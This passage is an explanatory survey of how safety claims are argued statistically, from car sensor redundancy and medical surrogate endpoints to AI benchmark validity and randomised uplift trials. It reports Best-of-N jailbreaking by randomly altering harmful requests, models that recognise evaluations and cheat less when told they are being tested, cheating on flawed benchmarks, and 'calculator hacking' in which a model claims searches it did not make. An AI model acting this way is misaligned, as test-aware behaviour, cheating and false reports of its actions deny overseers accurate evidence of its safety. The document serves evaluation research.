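In other cases, engineers openly use judgement to set the size of the discount. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) starts from a detector that found 2,334 traffic cones and missed 106. The formulas leave an uncertainty of only 0.08%, so the engineers add more by hand to cover what they don't know about the quality of the dataset. Looking into the causes of the errors could replace some of this guesswork. If all three wrong labels in the earlier example came from one annotator who worked on night scenes,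 the developer could relabel those scenes and would not need to distrust the rest.

### How BMW reduced the amount of testing

Werling and colleagues avoid the approval trap by testing components and calculating how often the whole system will fail. Their introductory example is a car with a camera, a lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and a radar. It brakes if at least two of the three detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 representative encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times.

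Dividing failures by tests would give the first sensor a failure rate of zero, which is too optimistic. Werling and colleagues instead estimate each rate as (failures + 1) ÷ (tests + 2), giving 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. These are average estimates, and for a test without failures they are about a third of the 95% bound. The car fails to brake only if at least two sensors miss the pedestrian:

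p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

To reach the same estimate by testing the complete system, BMW would need about 91,000 stops without a failure. The paper rounds this to 100,000 and concludes that the design and the assumptions reduce the data needed by a factor of 100.

Almost all of that reduction depends on the sensors failing independently. The formula multiplies their failure rates, which is correct only if they don't tend to fail in the same encounters. Suppose instead that the sensors miss pedestrians only when the pedestrian stands still against a cluttered background, which happens in one encounter in 100. In those encounters the sensors miss about 10%, 20% and 30% of pedestrians, so their overall failure rates are the same as before. But two or more sensors now fail together about once in 1,000 encounters, roughly 90 times the calculated rate.

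The test could easily miss this. Even with the shared weakness, there is a 38% chance that two sensors would never fail together in 1,000 encounters. The data alone therefore can't justify assuming independence, and the developer needs a reason to believe that the sensors share no important cause of failure.

Using different kinds of sensor is one such reason, and training each sensor's software on separately collected data is another. Werling and colleagues don't consider either sufficient. They report that radar and lidar can both struggle to distinguish stationary objects from the background, and that rain shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and lengthens the car's stopping distance. Outside the introductory example, they include such shared influences in a Bayesian network. They recommend drawing the network's arrows from cause to effect when there are too few data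 to estimate the dependence directly.

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) uses a similar voting rule for an aircraft's sign detector, but the votes come from successive detections instead of different sensors. As in the stop-sign example, repeated detections help little if the same thing hides the sign every time. Successive images from one camera have even more causes in common than a camera and a radar do.

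To find shared influences, BMW's engineers run experiments on a test track. They choose factors such as the vehicle's speed and the angle of a car intruding into its lane, set them to high and low values, and measure how far away each sensor detects the obstacle. These are interventions in Pearl's sense. The paper uses artificial data to illustrate a common mistake, which is to change only one factor at a time. In 100 runs done this way, the angle appears to have no effect, but it has a clear effect in 96 runs that cover all combinations of four factors. The first experiment did not show the effect because it changed the angle only at low speed, and the angle matters only at high speed.

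The engineers then simulate the complete system. In another illustrative calculation, one scenario alone produces about 1.1 severe or fatal injuries per million hours, while the total allowance is 0.15. Most of the risk comes from high speed, so the engineers limit how much faster the car may drive than traffic in the next lane.

The final risk estimate leaves out ordinary software bugs, because Werling and colleagues know of no broadly accepted statistical method for software reliability. BMW handles bugs with the techniques prescribed by ISO 26262. The estimate also covers only the hazardous scenarios the engineers identified, and Werling and colleagues say no known method can guarantee a complete list. BMW's approach replaces millions of hours of driving with far fewer tests, many of them causal experiments, and with assumptions about what those experiments might have missed.

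### Rare harmful outputs from frontier models

Testing a chatbot costs much less than test-driving a car, and a developer can send a model a million questions without endangering anyone. The number of tests required is therefore less of an obstacle for chatbots, but the other assumptions are harder to satisfy.

Testing for the rarest failures still requires very large samples. If a model gives no harmful answer to 10,000 representative questions, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.03%. At 100 million questions a day, a model at that bound would give 30,000 harmful answers daily. To support a rate below one a day with the same confidence, the developer would need 300 million questions without a harmful answer. The developer would also need a way to recognise harmful answers, and an automatic grader that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones would produce 300,000 false alarms in such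 a test.

Input frequencies are harder to match. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, describe reliability as a "user-centred" property that depends on how people behave. They estimate the probability that a classifier gets a randomly chosen input wrong from how often different inputs occur and tests of how small changes to an input affect the answer. For a general-purpose model, input frequencies change as people find new uses for it, and partly in response to the model itself.

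Attackers make this worse because they look for inputs on which the model fails. A prompt that made up one in a billion test questions can become common within hours once somebody posts it online, so k in the earlier inequality has no useful upper limit. Users' attempts aren't independent either, since a person who fails once can adjust the question and try again.

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of repeated attempts by randomly changing harmful requests, for example by shuffling letters or switching capitals. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave a harmful answer to 89% of the requests when they tried 10,000 variations of each. A low failure rate per attempt can produce such a result. If each attempt had an independent one in 5,000 chance of success, someone who tried 10,000 times would have an 86% chance of succeeding at least once. A safety argument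 therefore has to specify whether its failure rate applies to a single attempt or to a user who keeps trying.

Some researchers try to estimate rare failures without waiting for them to occur. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton compare several methods on small language models. One of them, importance sampling, searches for inputs that produce the rare output and then corrects for having looked for them:

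P(failure) = average of [failure × P(x) ÷ Q(x)] over inputs x drawn from Q

P(x) is how often an input occurs in use, Q(x) is how often it occurs in the test, and "failure" is 1 if the model fails and 0 otherwise. If people with tall boxes make up half of the test crossings but only 1% of real ones, each miss among them counts as one-fiftieth of a miss. A test can therefore concentrate on difficult cases and still estimate the overall failure rate. Importance sampling gave better estimates than a method that extrapolated from the models' internal activity, and both did better than simple random sampling. But importance sampling requires P(x), and nobody can specify how often each possible question will reach a chatbot next month.

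Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how likely each question is to produce a harmful answer, even if the model usually refuses. A question with a 1% chance of a harmful answer will probably look safe if it is asked only once. They found that the highest probability in a sample of questions rises predictably as the sample grows, and used this trend to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set. The forecasts worked for sets up to about a thousand times as large as the sample, on behaviours including help with dangerous chemistry.

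This improves on the zero-failure bound, which counts a question that almost produced a harmful answer as a plain success. The forecast still depends on the additional questions coming from the same source as the tested ones. It can estimate the risk from whichever of a billion ordinary questions is most likely to produce a harmful answer, but not from a new kind of attack unlike any of the tested questions.

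The simple bound remains useful for narrower claims about the same models. A hospital might use a language model to sort incoming letters by urgency. If clinicians check 3,000 letters drawn at random from the past year and find no urgent letter that the model marked as routine, the hospital can claim with 95% confidence that the model makes this error on fewer than one letter in 1,000. The hospital doesn't need a theory of how the model reads to make this claim, provided that the mix of letters stays much the same and the supplier doesn't change the model.

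## Studies of whether a proxy metric tracks safety

A proxy metric is a measurement that developers use in place of the outcome they care about because it is faster, cheaper or safer to obtain. A car maker can't drive 11.6 million km before every software update, and waiting for a catastrophe is not an acceptable way to measure its risk. Road engineers count near-misses because crashes are rare. AI companies run benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, to learn about a model before the public uses it.

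A proxy belongs in a safety argument only if it varies with the safety outcome, both over the range that matters and in the conditions of use. The range matters because a score that separates bad detectors from mediocre ones may not separate good from excellent. The overlap score for pedestrian boxes does not reliably vary with safety, because a higher score can go with a box that leaves somebody's arm outside it. Whether other metrics meet these conditions depends on what the developer wants to compare.

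### Comparing systems and improving one system

Suppose three companies make warehouse robots, and each releases an update with a larger detection network. In these invented figures, the score is the percentage of people detected in a standard set of images, and collisions are counted per million hours.

| Company | Score before | Collisions before | Score after | Collisions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
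| A | 70 | 30 | 76 | 34 |
| B | 80 | 20 | 86 | 24 |
| C | 90 | 10 | 96 | 14 |

Among the original robots, a score ten points higher goes with ten fewer collisions, and across all six versions the correlation between score and collisions is −0.83. The pattern between companies arises because richer companies buy both better cameras and better brakes. However, every update raised the score and made the robot more dangerous, because the larger network finds more people but takes longer to process each image, so the robot brakes later. A buyer can use the score to choose a robot, but an engineer at company A who used the same trend to predict the update's effect would expect collisions to fall from 30 to 24, when they actually rise to 34.

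A metric that works within one system can also mislead when used to compare several. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined the Brier score, which compares the probabilities a model gives with what turns out to be true. Researchers use it to test calibration, meaning whether answers given a 70% probability are right 70% of the time. It may isolate calibration when they compare techniques on a single model. Across language models, however, it had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, so it mostly ranked the models by accuracy. A measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of only 20.1%.

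### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have dealt with this problem for decades. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement, such as blood pressure, that a trial uses in place of an outcome that matters to patients, such as a stroke. In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal criterion. The treatment Z must affect both the surrogate S and the true outcome T, S must predict T, and

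P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

For a surrogate to pass this test, a doctor who knows its value must gain nothing in forecasting the outcome by also knowing which treatment the patient received. The robots' detection score fails because an original robot with a score of 80 has 20 collisions, while the trend among updated robots implies 30 at the same score.

The best-known warning about proxy metrics comes from heart drugs. Heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed those beats, so doctors prescribed them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then randomised patients whose extra beats one of the drugs had already suppressed, so the treatment had worked in all of them as judged by the proxy. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.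 The extra beats did predict death, but the drugs could also cause fatal rhythm disturbances.

Prentice's criterion is hard to verify. Failing to find a difference between treatments doesn't prove there is none, and because nobody randomises the surrogate, a hidden common cause of the surrogate and the outcome can make a poor surrogate meet the criterion. Statisticians therefore also compare trials to see whether treatments with a larger effect on the surrogate have a larger effect on the outcome. This correlation between trials differs from the correlation between patients, just as the effect of the robot updates differs from the trend between companies.

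The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts well-validated surrogates, such as blood pressure, for ordinary approval. For serious diseases, it also grants accelerated approval based on a surrogate that is only "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, and normally requires the company to confirm the benefit afterwards. In 2008, the agency approved bevacizumab for advanced breast cancer because it delayed tumour growth. It revoked that approval in 2011, after further trials found a smaller delay and no evidence that patients lived longer. A 2022 change in the law allows the agency to require that the confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Its public list of surrogates specifies the disease, the patients and how the drug works, so a surrogate it accepts for one kind of drug doesn't automatically count for another.

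### Near-misses and crashes

Feng Guo of Virginia Tech and his colleagues proposed that near-crashes can be used in place of crashes if the two have similar causal mechanisms and their frequencies are strongly correlated. Slides from VTTI, the university's transport institute, list 69 crashes, 761 near-crashes and 8,295 less serious incidents. Adding near-crashes to crashes makes estimates more precise, but in data of this kind it consistently understated how much factors such as distraction raise crash risk.

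Most validation studies check only the second condition. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) used data from Google to compare hard braking with police-reported crashes on about 166,000 stretches of road in California and Virginia. After adjusting for road type, ramps and lanes, it found a statistically significant relation in both states. The coefficient on the logarithm of the braking rate was 0.23 in Virginia but only 0.02 in California. If the logarithms are natural, ten times as much hard braking goes with about 70% more crashes in Virginia and 5% more in California. With so many stretches of road, even a very weak relation can be statistically significant.

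The crash records covered ten years but the braking data covered only one recent month, so the study mostly captures lasting differences between roads. A city could use hard braking to choose which junctions to inspect first. But a developer of automated cars can't use either coefficient to predict what will happen if its cars brake hard less often, because software that reacts too late, or not at all, also reduces hard braking.

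A fixed ratio of crashes to near-misses is also unstable, which is one reason *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) gives for turning to extreme value theory, the statistics of rare, extreme events. Researchers measure the time to collision, the number of seconds until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed course. They select near-misses in which this time fell below a threshold u, and let y be how far below the threshold it fell. The theory gives an approximate formula for the share of near-misses that come closer than y:

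P(Y > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ describes the spread and ξ the shape of the tail. In a crash, the time reaches zero, so y = u. Multiplying P(Y > u) by the number of near-misses gives the expected number of crashes without any crash data.

The answer depends heavily on ξ. Take a threshold of 1.5 seconds and σ = 0.35:

| Shape ξ | Near-misses more than 0.5 seconds below the threshold | Crashes per 100,000 near-misses |
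|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 21% | 371 |
| −0.20 | 19% | 6 |
| −0.25 | 17% | 0 |

With 100 recorded near-misses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.08, which is too large to distinguish reliably between these rows. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) criticises the method's assumptions about the tail, and says near-miss measures can reliably rank severity but not quantify absolute risk.

Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, tested the method at five junctions in Leeds that had between 0.33 and 2.67 crashes a year. They simulated an hour of traffic five times at each junction, using a driving model trained on human driving from 19 countries. All five predictions fell within the 95% confidence intervals for the real crash rates when they fitted each run separately and averaged the results,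 compared with three when they pooled the runs first.

That support is weaker than it sounds, because three years of records contain so few crashes that the intervals are very wide. A guess of 1.5 crashes a year at every junction would also have fallen within all five intervals. A guess of one a year would have had a smaller average error (0.53 crashes) than either version of the method (0.61 and 0.56). However, the junction with the highest averaged prediction did have the most crashes.

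Liu and colleagues also counted the crashes in the simulation. At one junction, the simulated crashes implied a rate of 47,304 a year, compared with a real rate of 2.67. The model had learned from many human near-misses but few, if any, crashes, so it could imitate near-misses without reproducing how crashes occur.

Guo's condition about mechanisms matters even more for automated cars. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes studies that applied extreme value theory to near-misses recorded by automated vehicles' own sensors in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. These records are useful for estimating the risk on a road. But a car that fails to detect a lorry can't record a near-miss with it, so the data may omit the failures that matter most in a safety argument about the car.

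### Neuron coverage and defects

Testers of conventional software measure code coverage, the share of a program's code that their tests execute. Because a few images can execute all the code of a neural network, *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed instead measuring neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input activates. In three networks that read handwritten digits, a standard set of 10,000 test images activated only 58%, 76% and 84% of the neurons. If activating more neurons makes a test set more thorough, neuron coverage distinguishes thorough test sets from superficial ones better than code coverage does.

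Later researchers checked whether tests with higher coverage find more defects. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared several coverage criteria with the number of faults that different test sets revealed, and concluded that coverage is not a good indicator of fault detection. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, found that searching for inputs that raise coverage was less effective than using the network's gradients to search directly for errors. They also found that retraining with the gradient-based inputs didn't repair the defects found through coverage. Searching for coverage may therefore reveal some faults that the gradient-based search misses.

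The size of a test set is a confounder, because more tests activate more neurons and find more faults. In 2014, Laura Inozemtseva and Reid Holmes studied 31,000 test suites for conventional Java programs. They found only a low to moderate correlation between coverage and fault detection once they held the number of tests constant.

In 2020, Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues deliberately raised neuron coverage, and the resulting test sets found fewer defects and contained inputs that were less natural. For a developer who wants to use coverage as a target, that experiment is more relevant than any correlation measured across existing test sets.

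*Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports the opposite result, a significant positive correlation between coverage and test failures in every model. But it measured coverage only of "critical pathways", chains of neurons that its analysis had already linked to faults. Covering these pathways may well expose more errors than covering the whole network, but the developer first has to identify them.

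### What AI safety benchmarks measure

Ren and colleagues asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general capability. They ran 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks and combined the results into one capability score, which accounted for about 71% of the variation between models. They then calculated its rank correlation with many safety benchmarks, scored so that higher always meant safer. These are some of their results:

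| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge that could help with weapons | −87.5% |

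ETHICS and TruthfulQA correlated with capability about as strongly as the capability benchmarks correlated with each other, which was 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues reported that around half of the safety benchmarks correlated with capability this strongly.

A benchmark that correlates highly with capabilities can still be useful, because more capable models may cause fewer accidents. But training a larger model will raise a company's TruthfulQA score without any safety work, and the last row suggests that other risks may rise at the same time. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is valid, since random scores would have one too.

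Safety benchmarks that claim to measure the same thing should agree with one another. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks, eight of which they later excluded. For benchmarks of refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, correlations between tests of the same concept were often near zero or negative. Sharing a scoring format predicted agreement better than sharing a concept did, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138 respectively. Desai and colleagues caution that a concept such as bias may have several independent parts, in which case weak agreement wouldn't mean the benchmarks were badly designed. Even so, a buyer can't treat one bias score as a substitute for another.

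Wrong answers on BBQ, a widely reported bias benchmark, can reflect poor reasoning rather than bias. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't tell us. A biased model might answer "John", but a model that reasons badly might too. Desai and colleagues found that rankings by BBQ accuracy resembled rankings on reasoning benchmarks more than those on other bias benchmarks. Ren and colleagues had found a −37.3% correlation with capability for BBQ's ambiguous questions, like this one, but 76.8% for questions whose context supplies the answer. Combining both kinds of question into a single accuracy figure hides this difference.

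Studies often test too few models to support any conclusion. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. Among seven models, the correlation between correctly recognising harmless behaviour and avoiding harmful tasks was −0.64, which looked like a trade-off, but it was +0.02 among 18 models. A quarter of random samples of seven from those 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

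Scoring rules cause further problems. On R-Judge, which tests whether a model can recognise unsafe actions by an agent, answering "unsafe" every time scored 0.690, better than five of the 21 models. On AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks, a failed attempt counts as safe. The highest safety score in the main comparison, 0.89, belonged to Llama-3.1-8B, one of the least capable models.

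The most encouraging result was a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm safety and resistance to jailbreaks, which Wang and colleagues found after adjusting for general knowledge. Both tests measure willingness to help with harm, so AgentHarm seems to capture something besides capability. But the sample contained only 19 models, the interval for the correlation ran from 0.17 to 0.97, and neither test measures harm to real people.

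### Whether test results predict behaviour in use

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared forecasts of a new model's misbehaviour with its behaviour after release. To make the forecasts, they took conversations between users and an earlier ChatGPT model, had the new model write the next reply, and used an automatic grader to count 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they applied the same grader to the new model's real replies.

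The predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 combinations of misbehaviour and release. But some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others, and a forecast can correlate highly with the actual rates just by reproducing those differences. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were on average no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's.

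The simulation's predictions were more useful for misbehaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where they got the direction right 84% of the time. OpenAI's conventional evaluation, which uses prompts that made earlier models misbehave, was right 54% of the time on the categories it covers, little better than chance. The simulation was right 92% of the time on the same categories. A test made of difficult prompts can reveal weaknesses but still be a poor guide to whether ordinary users will encounter a problem more or less often.

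The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. The real rates are also proxies, since they measure how often the grader flagged a reply, not how often a reply harmed anyone.

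Software around the model can also change how a proxy metric relates to safety. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) found that the same supporting software raised one model's score on a measure to the maximum and left another model's score unchanged. In medicine, a study of more than 300,000 real interactions, cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), found that models with strong benchmark results still gave some clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers.

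There is less evidence that capability tests predict a real capacity for harm. WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help with biological, chemical and cyber attacks. A high score doesn't show that someone using the model could make a pathogen, which also takes equipment and laboratory skill. Randomised trials of AI assistance can test that more directly.

An argument that a model is incapable of serious harm requires only that a dangerous model would not do badly on the proxy test. A test that is easier than the real task can meet this condition, provided the model is trying to pass. Failing such a test is therefore more informative than passing it, and the test loses most of its value once every leading model passes.

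### When developers optimise the metric

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways this happens, only one of which is mainly about causation.

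The simplest way a proxy metric can mislead is that choosing the highest score partly selects for luck. Suppose half the variation in robots' detection scores reflects safety and the other half is unrelated to it. The robot with the best score will then, on average, be only half as far ahead in safety as in score. A relation can also break down at extremes. Slower robots may have fewer collisions at ordinary speeds, but people can trip over a robot that barely moves. People can also game a test. For example, a supplier could train a sensor to recognise the black cylinder used in an approval test. A model might do something similar by behaving better when it recognises a test. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to identify evaluations, it correctly identified at least 98.9% of conversations from conventional evaluations and mistook 5.4% of real conversations for tests.

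Causal failure happens when a developer changes the metric by a route that doesn't affect the outcome, or that affects it in the opposite direction. It can happen without luck, extreme values or cheating. The heart drugs are one example. Another is training models to forget the dangerous knowledge that WMDP tests. This can greatly lower WMDP scores, but in one model it suppressed the answers without removing what the model knew. Jakub Łucki and colleagues showed in 2024 that fine-tuning that model on ten unrelated examples brought most of the knowledge back.

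The remedies also differ. Retesting on fresh cases reduces the effect of luck, staying within the tested range avoids the extremes, and keeping tests secret makes gaming harder. None of these would have revealed the danger of the heart drugs, because the measurements of extra heartbeats were accurate. Only comparing patients' outcomes with and without the drugs could have revealed it.

### Using a proxy that is not a cause

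A proxy can be useful without causing the outcome it predicts. Sailors can use a falling barometer to predict a storm, although pushing the needle up won't prevent one. Similarly, a developer can use a benchmark to detect danger as long as the model isn't trained to do well on it and someone rechecks the correlation between scores and danger after each change to the system.

This reply is right in principle, but both conditions are hard to meet. A developer who trains ten versions of a model and releases the one with the best safety score has optimised the score, even if no version was trained on it. Keeping a second benchmark in reserve helps only if the two have different weaknesses. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks scored by an AI judge tended to agree even when they covered different concepts, so a second benchmark with the same kind of judge may share the first one's errors.

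Rechecking a proxy requires data on the real outcome, and developers use proxies because that data is scarce. For common misbehaviour, a company with millions of users can compare its forecasts with real conversations soon after release, much as the FDA asks for confirmation after an accelerated approval. A developer can't check a proxy for catastrophic misuse that way. The best available substitute may be a less serious outcome that occurs often enough to measure. The developer then has to show that this outcome arises in the same way as the catastrophe, as Guo's condition about mechanisms requires.

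## Experiments that change the system, its inputs or its users' access

In 1747 James Lind, a Royal Navy surgeon, divided twelve sailors with scurvy into six pairs and gave each pair a different remedy. The two who ate oranges and lemons recovered fastest, and one was fit for duty after six days. The trial was tiny, but Lind had changed the remedy while keeping the sailors' diet and quarters the same, so he could compare the remedies without knowing about vitamin C, which nobody isolated until about 1930.

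Developers can experiment on AI systems in the same way, by changing the system, the conditions it meets or who has access to it while holding everything else fixed. This lets them estimate P(Y | do(X)) without the causal graph that analysts use to calculate effects from records. Experiments also provide the most direct support for the causal arguments in Lee and colleagues' scheme.

### Changing the inputs and surroundings

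A simulator could show whether wet floors or hooded coats make the warehouse robot miss people on rainy days. The team can stage 1,000 difficult crossings twice, with the same people, clothes and lighting, and make the floor wet only the second time. These results are invented:

| | Seen on wet floor | Missed on wet floor |
|---|---|---|
| Seen on dry floor | 981 | 12 |
| Missed on dry floor | 2 | 5 |

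The robot misses 7 people on the dry floor and 17 on the wet one, so water raises the share it misses by one percentage point. Only the 14 crossings with different results are evidence of water's effect. If water made no difference, the miss in each of the 14 would be equally likely to happen on either floor, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur about 1.3% of the time. Two separate sets of 1,000 crossings with the same totals would be weaker evidence, because chance would produce a gap this large about 4% of the time.

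The team still doesn't know whether reflected lamps dazzle the camera or the mirror image of a person's legs confuses the network. Matt flooring would probably solve either problem, so the team can install it without finding out.

A simulator can also rerun an accident, which nobody can do in reality. In 2021 Waymo's researchers reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and ran simulations in which their software replaced one of the human drivers. When it replaced the driver who had set off the crash (52 simulations), no crash occurred. When it replaced the other driver (39 simulations), it avoided 82% and made another 10% less severe. But the sample contained only crashes that human drivers had been in, so the experiment could not count any new kinds of crash that the software might cause.

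Researchers who work with driving simulators distinguish between relative and absolute validity. A simulator has relative validity if a change has an effect in the same direction and of roughly the same relative size as on the road. It has absolute validity if its numbers match those from the road. The warehouse team needs only relative validity to choose a floor, but it would need absolute validity to take a failure rate from the simulator. The simulated junction in Leeds that implied 47,304 crashes a year lacked absolute validity.

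In 2016, Adrien Gaidon and colleagues built virtual copies of five driving videos filmed in Germany. To check the simulator, they ran tracking software trained on real images on both the originals and the copies, and found that it behaved similarly. They then changed the weather, the lighting or the camera angle in the copies but kept the traffic the same, and some of these changes greatly reduced the software's performance. The check supports the simulator in the original weather, but they couldn't check the simulated fog because they had no real film of the same traffic in fog.

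A test track gives a more direct check. In 2020 Daniel Fremont and colleagues used a simulator to find safe and unsafe versions of a scene in which a pedestrian crosses in front of an automated car, then repeated a selection of them with a real car and a dummy. About 60% of the runs that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track, as were about 7% of those that were safe in simulation. The sample was small. Still, the false alarms would only have wasted a developer's time, while testing only in simulation would have missed the danger in that 7% of runs.

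For language models, experimenters can often do without a simulator, since they can change one line of a real prompt. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, took a task with a planted opportunity to cheat and ran it with and without an opening line which stated that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Both models came from Anthropic, the company that develops Claude:

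| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The line made little difference to the older model but cut cheating by about four-fifths in the newer one, Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 may have recognised a test, or the mention of behaviour may have reminded it to behave. A second control, with a line of similar length on an unrelated topic, would help to separate these explanations.

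The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. According to peralice, the line was chosen as the most informative change from earlier tests. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a task from an ordinary benchmark that had exploitable flaws but no planted temptation. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that behaves well in obvious traps will behave well elsewhere.

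### Giving people access to a model

To find out how much a model would help someone trying to grow a virus, researchers measure uplift, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines as a change in human capability or performance that is attributable to AI access. As a ratio:

uplift = P(success | do(model and internet)) ÷ P(success | do(internet only))

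*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory, which ran from June to August 2025. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

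| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |
| A typical task, estimated from all the tasks | – | – | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

The first row is the outcome that Hong and colleagues registered in advance, and it shows no significant difference. That is much weaker than showing that the models gave no help, because the interval is compatible with models that cut the success rate by three-quarters and with models that multiply it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. The rates they observed were much lower, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. A developer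 whose acceptance criterion was "at most double" couldn't cite this trial as evidence of meeting it.

Only the third row is statistically significant, but random assignment protects it least because it excludes everyone who missed more than four of the 39 sessions. If the models kept some struggling participants coming who would otherwise have given up, or drove others away, the remaining participants in the two groups would no longer be comparable.

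Hong and colleagues also found that participants who used the models more didn't do significantly better at growing cells, and they take this as evidence against a simple relation between use and success. But participants chose how much to use the models, and those who were struggling may have asked more questions, which could hide a benefit.

There were signs that the models helped in part. The group with models got further at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and grew cells successfully about six days earlier. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues for such detailed records over a single yes-or-no test because they show how people use a model. These records are more informative, but comparing more outcomes also makes a false positive more likely. With 20 independent comparisons and no real effect, there is a 64% probability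 that at least one result will be significant at the usual 5% level, so it matters that Hong and colleagues named their main outcome beforehand.

The trial did not establish why the success rate was low. Participants may have lacked the tacit knowledge that laboratory work requires, meaning practical skill that people acquire only by doing it, or the models may have given bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues reviewed the transcripts and notebooks for a task in which participants had to choose DNA fragments on a computer and then join them at the bench. Hong and colleagues had recorded 56 participants with models as requesting the right fragments, but only 12 of them completed the task, so most appeared to have failed at the bench.

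The notebooks showed that many participants had requested several fragments and then used the wrong ones, and that a few had chosen an unsuitable method. Only 29 of the 56 participants had a plan that could have worked. The 12 who succeeded were 21% of all participants but 41% of those with a workable plan, so bad plans explain a good part of what had looked like poor lab skills. This is still a comparison within one group and not a randomised result, and the people who found the right fragments may also have been better at lab work. A follow-up trial could settle the question by giving a correct plan to a randomly chosen half of the participants.

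If tacit knowledge was the obstacle, better advice from newer models will help novices only a little. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes, so repeating the trial with them might show more uplift.

Novices gain far more from models on tasks they can finish at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people biology problems from eight sets, some of which took up to 13 hours. Those with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with results from experts, they also did better than the experts, who worked without models.

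This interval is well above 1, but the design is weaker than that of the laboratory trial. Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned only the participants with engineering backgrounds. Ten other participants alternated between working with and without models, which controls for differences in ability but not for what they learned during the study. Participants inevitably knew whether they had a model, and a few found questions from two of the sets online.

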